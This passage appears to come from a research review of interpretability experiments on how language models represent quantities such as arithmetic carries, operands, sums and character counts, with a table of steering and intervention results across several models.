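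Wurgaft and colleagues avoided some of this problem by testing in the opposite direction. They searched for activations that would make the probabilities change in the natural order, without using the activation curve as a target. The paths they found followed that curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the only task with ordinary numbers, the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines. The search covered only 32 of the 64 directions used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a path outside those 32.

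These results are a reason to interpret negative steering results cautiously, including Dalton's failure to change the carry by steering along a probe's direction. They matter less for swaps, which use coordinates from a real prompt and do not pass through the points in between. A curved encoding alone therefore does not explain why swapping the carry fails.

### Results for five quantities

The scores below have different baselines, so they cannot be ranked against each other. A patch that did nothing would score about 25 percent on the carry in Llama-3.1-8B but zero on the whole predicted answer in Olmo.

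| Quantity | Model | Intervention | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operands | Llama-3-8B | Replace the vectors at all positions except the last, up to layer 16 | Exact source answer | About 99% |
| One operand | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS at the last token, before the layer 18 MLP | IIA | 61.7% for the first, 63.8% for the second |
| Sum | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS at the last token, after the layer 18 MLP | IIA | 96.6% |
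| Carry | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS with 16 dimensions, best layer | IIA on random and matched pairs | 65% |
| Carry in written working | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, final version | Boundless DAS before the column's calculation | Whole predicted answer | 12.5% |
| Which number is larger | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Swap one direction at layer 15 | Model writes the smaller number | 100% if the first number differs, 65% if the second does |
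| Character count | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Move the count along its curve in early layers | Change in newline prediction, one prompt | The model changed whether it broke the line |
| Character count | Llama-3.1-8B | Remove the curve's three main directions at layer 5 | Average error in the line's length, width 150 | Rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters |
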